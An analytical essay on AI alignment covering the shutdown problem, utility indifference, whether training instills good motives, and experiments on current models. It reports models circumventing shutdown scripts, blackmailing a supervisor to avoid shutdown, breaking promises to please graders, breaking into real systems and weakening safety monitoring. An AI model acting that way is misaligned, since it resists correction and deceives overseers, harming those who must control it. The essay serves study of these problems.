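Szabo also defended law in his reply to Dai. He called it the work of millions of people over more than a millennium, tested every day on agents with very different values, and doubted that any philosophy invented from scratch could compete. A lawyer in the same discussion answered that law rests on coercion by individual officials, and that legislators can overturn almost any court-made rule. Another participant observed that the financial industry often outmaneuvers its regulators, and that restraining the weak is easier than restraining the strong. This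 commenter thought civilian control of the military was a closer parallel to governing AI. Coups have become rarer in developed countries, but apparently more because of changes in ideology and technology than law. Most soldiers who could seize power do not want to, which is much closer to the niceness principle than to Hanson's view.

One of Hanson's readers asked why designers who could make robots value obeying the law would not give them other good values too. A writer on LessWrong responded that the answer depends on how AI develops. If one AI rapidly outgrows everyone else, its values will decide what happens, and its makers should concentrate on those. If AIs improve gradually and no single one overpowers society, most people will deal with AIs that somebody else built. They will find it hard to verify those AIs' values but easier to see whether the AIs follow simple rules. People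 already treat companies this way. An inspector can find out, with some effort, whether a firm gives its workers proper breaks, but could hardly establish whether its break policy is the best one by everybody's values.

### What to design first and what to trust in use

Szabo and Hanson disagree with Yudkowsky about what to design first. Szabo would put the effort into secure computers and Hanson into institutions that humans and AIs can share, and neither thinks the AI's values deserve most of the attention. Barak and the DeepMind researchers are much closer to Yudkowsky on this point, since they also want developers to shape what the AI is disposed to do. They differ from him mainly over what to trust once the AI is running.

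A developer could follow the niceness principle and still end up depending on backstops. After doing their best on the AI's motives, they might have better evidence that its abilities are limited, or that the safeguards around it work, than that its motives are good. They can take that evidence into account without violating the principle, as long as they don't treat it as a reason to stop working on motives.

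The harder decision is whether to make the next model more capable while its motives remain uncertain. Under the omnipotence test, the developer should fix the design first. If progress is gradual, as Shah and colleagues assume, the developer could instead increase capability in steps and test the safeguards at each one.

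## Whether an AI can be built that does not want to do harm

The niceness principle is useful only if designers can give an AI the motives they want and tell whether they have succeeded. Since at least 2010, researchers have worked on one small part of this task, which is to design an AI that doesn't mind having an off-switch.

### The shutdown button

Suppose an AI's only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose also that getting the coffee is worth 10, being shut down first is worth 0, and disabling the shutdown button subtracts 1. The chance that its operators will press the button before it finishes is 0.3. If the AI leaves the button alone, its expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. If it disables the button, it is certain to get the coffee, for a value of 10 − 1 = 9. It therefore disables the button, even though nobody gave it a desire to survive.

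The designers could try making shutdown more attractive. If shutdown is worth 12, leaving the button alone yields 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 12 = 10.6, but the AI can get 12 − 1 = 11 by forcing a press. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) proved general versions of both results in *Corrigibility*. They thought the second could be very dangerous, because an AI that couldn't reach its own button might deliberately cause harm to make the programmers press it.

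Utility indifference sets the value of a button press to what the AI would expect to get without one, which here is 10. The AI then gains nothing by causing or preventing a press.

| Value of shutdown | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Force a press | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9 | −1 | Disables it |
| 12 | 10.6 | 9 | 11 | Forces a press |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | Leaves it alone |

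This AI would leave the button alone at any shutdown value between about 6.7 and 11.4, which seems to give the designers some room for error. They have that room only because interfering would lose the AI a lot of value. If it lost only 0.1 by interfering, the range would shrink to between about 9.7 and 10.1. A more capable AI will probably find ways to interfere that lose it less, so the designers have to set the shutdown value more precisely as the AI improves.

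The right value for a press also changes while the AI is running. If the coffee machine develops a fault and the AI now expects only 6 from carrying on, a press worth 10 becomes attractive. The version of utility indifference that Soares and colleagues studied therefore adjusts the value of a press as the AI's prospects change. The idea came from their co-author Stuart Armstrong. In *Utility indifference* (2010), he imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. A very intelligent AI would take control of the explosives or the guard, so Armstrong considered making it indifferent instead.

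Adjusting the value creates an odd incentive. Suppose the AI gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, which is worth 10. The adjustment makes a press worth 10 too, so the AI builds the arm, even though doing so doesn't make heads more likely. Soares and colleagues hoped that a different way of reasoning about cause and effect might remove this incentive.

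They thought another fault would be harder to fix. If the button breaks, the AI can carry on and get 10 or repair the button first and get 9, whether or not anyone then presses it, so it leaves the button broken. In general, an indifferent AI will not sacrifice anything, however small, to keep its shutdown behavior working. If it writes software for heavy machinery, it will not spend any extra time making sure the machines stop when the operators press the button.

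No complete solution existed in 2015. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five of the 2015 paper's conditions across a class of problems in which the AI can shut itself down or tamper with its reward. The proof covers agents that maximize one running total of reward, so it does not rule out other designs.

Some simple learning programs already tolerate interruption. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes work by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong on Q-learning, a method in which a program rates each situation by the best action it could take next. An interruption doesn't lower that rating, so the program doesn't learn to avoid interruptions. A related method, Sarsa, rates situations by what actually happened and can learn to avoid interruptions, though a small change to the algorithm prevents this. But Orseau and Armstrong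 assumed the programs could not rewrite their own code.

### Tolerance and enthusiasm

The broken off-switch helps to explain Yudkowsky's rule that the AI must tolerate its operators' safety measures. An indifferent AI is tolerant because it leaves a working off-switch alone. An enthusiastic AI, as Yudkowsky describes it, would also report a damaged one to the programmers and try to repair it if they didn't respond.

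In the coffee example, the designers could create this enthusiasm by making a working button worth an extra 2. Repairing the button would then yield 10 + 2 − 1 = 11, so the AI would do it. But the AI would also have a reason to stop its operators from removing the button, even if they had a better safeguard to replace it. If the extra value were large enough, the AI might use enormous resources to check repeatedly that it could still be shut down. Soares and colleagues also noted this danger. Yudkowsky's preference for tolerance is supported by the fact that mistakes in what the AI wants from its button matter less if it has no urge to do anything about the button.

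The broken button also explains Yudkowsky's exception for safety code inside an AI that rewrites itself. Keeping the code takes a little memory and effort, so an indifferent AI drops it for the same reason it leaves the button broken. The designers need to give the AI a reason to keep the code that isn't also a reason to improve the code or defend it against them.

They could instead try to keep the AI from thinking about the button at all, which would be a form of limitation. But according to Arbital, the button is part of the world, so an AI that is good at explaining what it observes will tend to work out that the button exists.

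Arbital's *Generalized principle of cognitive alignment* suggests that designers ask how they themselves think about a safety problem, and whether the AI could think about it in a matching way. Programmers want an off-switch because they may have built the wrong AI. An AI that understood this might treat their attempt to switch it off as evidence that it would do harm if it kept running. Yudkowsky offers the principle mainly as a source of ideas, because this way of thinking would be complicated to get right.

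All these examples concern an AI that judges everything by a single measure, and critics doubt how much they show about other AIs. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an AI may have many goals, including respect for what people want. Staying switched on might serve one goal and damage the rest, especially if the AI was about to cause a catastrophe. He is right that instrumental convergence alone doesn't prove that an AI would resist shutdown in that situation. However, his argument helps only if the AI cares about something the catastrophe would destroy, and designers still have to build an AI that does.

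### Whether training produces good motives

Developers train a large language model until it behaves as they want, rather than writing numerical values such as 10 or 12 into it. Researchers disagree about what motives this training produces.

In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), Nate Soares argues that training is unlikely to make an AI kind in the way that people are. Kindness presumably helped our ancestors form alliances and so have more children, but a reputation for honesty could have helped in much the same way. Human kindness also depends on many details, such as how long people's patience lasts and which kinds of cheating they notice, and these details would probably differ in a mind very unlike ours. Soares also suspects that people feel empathy because they model others with the same mental machinery they use to model themselves. An AI might work differently and never develop empathy.

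His last argument is about how an AI might start to resolve conflicts among its own goals. Suppose it has learned to be kind only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. When it notices that its kindness doesn't extend to distant people, it might start being kind to them too, or it might stop being kind at all. Soares thinks small differences in how an AI resolves such conflicts could lead to very different behavior.

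One commenter argued from shard theory, which studies how values form through learning within a single lifetime and applies this to training AI. The commenter agreed that niceness would not appear by default, but thought that designers could aim for it without repeating human evolution. If empathy depends on a particular mental architecture, designers have learned something about which architecture to build. An AI that already valued altruism, and approved of valuing it, would try to resolve its inner conflicts in ways that kept the altruism. The commenter accepted that getting an AI to that point was probably difficult.

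This reply answers the claim that reflection will probably destroy good motives, but it doesn't explain how to instill them. MIRI's essay *The Problem* argues that current training can't reliably give an AI the goals its developers choose, whatever those goals are. Natural selection favored people who passed on their genes, but people ended up wanting things that had only been correlated with doing so, such as sweet and fatty food. Those tastes were a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Training may likewise give an AI goals that match the developers' goals only in familiar conditions.

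The essay compares a trained AI to a tiger that has learned not to eat its trainer. The tiger associates certain behaviors with certain outcomes, but it doesn't care whether the trainer lives, and it may attack if the trainer forgets to feed it. MIRI agrees with Carlsmith that developers can't safely test how an AI would use real power.

Carlsmith accepts that AIs may have strange motives, but thinks they can still be safe. In an essay he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic, he argues that strangeness matters most in an AI that pursues its own long-term vision of the world, because a small error in that vision could ruin everything if pursued hard enough. He would rather build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to go rogue. Such an AI needs a lasting aversion to certain actions, much as an honest person refuses to lie now even if doing so means they will tell five lies later. The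 aversion doesn't have to work as it would in a human, just as people find image classifiers reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes no person would.

He also thinks the comparison with evolution is misleading. Natural selection could not have made early humans care about genetic fitness because they had no concept of it. Language models learn from human writing, so they acquire concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early in training, before developers try to shape their motives. A model can understand honesty without caring about it, but later training can at least build on that understanding.

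Carlsmith's target is close to niceness as the principle defines it, and much narrower than the human compassion that Soares discusses. An AI can refuse to hurt people without loving them. But people want AIs to pursue some ambitious goals on their behalf, and refusing to break the law, for example, makes it harder to make money. Carlsmith concedes that a capable AI may then look for the nearest unblocked strategy, one that technically respects its aversions but is still harmful. He thinks relying on strange motives could work for AIs of intermediate ability, especially if safeguards leave them few ways to go rogue, but he calls it extremely dangerous for AIs smarter than people.

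### Tests on current models

Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues that tested whether language models let people switch them off. The researchers gave thirteen models a series of math problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

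Thorstad thinks the experiment provides little evidence that AIs would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The task was harmless, and the models had instructions to finish it. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. This suggests the models were confused about which instruction took priority, rather than determined to survive. But operators in an emergency may not have time to find the right wording.

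Models may also recognize a test, because descriptions of fixed scenarios can end up in their training data. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tries to avoid this by adding shutdown requests at different points in recordings of other tasks.

Finding out why a model behaves well is harder. During reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, an automatic grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. A model that wants to be honest and a model that wants a high score will act alike as long as the grader rewards honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated these two motives by changing what models believed about the grader.

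The researchers trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and another learned the reverse. Each copy then got a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the work. If the model cared about what its developers wanted, it should have sided with the leaders in both cases.

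The researchers tested versions of o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. A second test, in which models could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

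These results fit MIRI's warning that training can instill a substitute for the intended goal. They also show that developers can sometimes detect the substitute. When the researchers deliberately trained other models to please the grader, the users or the leaders, their method usually identified which of these a model had been trained to please. But the increase over o3's training was small or uncertain on some coding tasks, and the study doesn't show how the same models would have behaved after safety training.

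Højmark and colleagues doubt that ordinary safety training would remove the tendency, because a model that tries to please its grader can do very well in such training. They cite a 2025 experiment by Bronson Schoen and colleagues, in which training against scheming (covertly pursuing one's own aims) carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. Asking models directly doesn't solve the problem either. One model in the 2026 study said it should side with users because graders would reward it for doing so.

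Anthropic tries to shape its models' motives partly by describing the character it wants them to have. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), it attributes most foreseeable cases of unsafe AI to harmful values, limited knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom to turn good values into good actions. The company therefore wants Claude to have good values, but the chapter *Being Broadly Safe* gives even higher priority to not undermining human oversight. Claude need not obey blindly and may disagree with an instruction to stop, but it should not actively undermine the people entitled to give it.

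This is close to the tolerance that Yudkowsky asks for. The constitution also gives Claude a reason to accept such oversight, namely that a good person in its position would do so during the current period of AI development. Giving a reason is more in the spirit of cognitive alignment. If the training works, Claude will accept oversight even when its other values are slightly wrong. But the constitution states what Anthropic wants, and a model that mainly wanted to please its graders could also learn to follow it.

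### Wanting harm and ignoring it

Recent incidents suggest that an AI can do damage without wanting to hurt anyone. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that Claude models had pursued their tasks recklessly when they broke into real computer systems during security tests they had been told were simulations. In October, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring after taking routine instructions as permission.

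Neither company's account describes an AI that set out to hurt people. A reckless AI does damage because it doesn't take enough care to avoid it, but a model can also do harm deliberately because the harm is useful to it. In a fictional scenario that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 learned from emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown.

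The distinction affects which remedy would work. Developers can try to make a reckless model more careful, for example by training it to stop and ask when it is unsure whether a system is real. That would not help with a model that understands the harm and decides its goal justifies it.

In both cases, though, the AI cares too little about avoiding harm compared with finishing its task. Taken literally, "not wanting to hurt people" would describe an AI that was indifferent to them, which would not be safe. Just as the indifferent AI in the coffee example would not spend 1 to repair its button, this AI would not spend 1 to avoid hurting people. To satisfy the purpose of the niceness principle, an AI has to care enough about avoiding harm to do its task more slowly or leave it unfinished.
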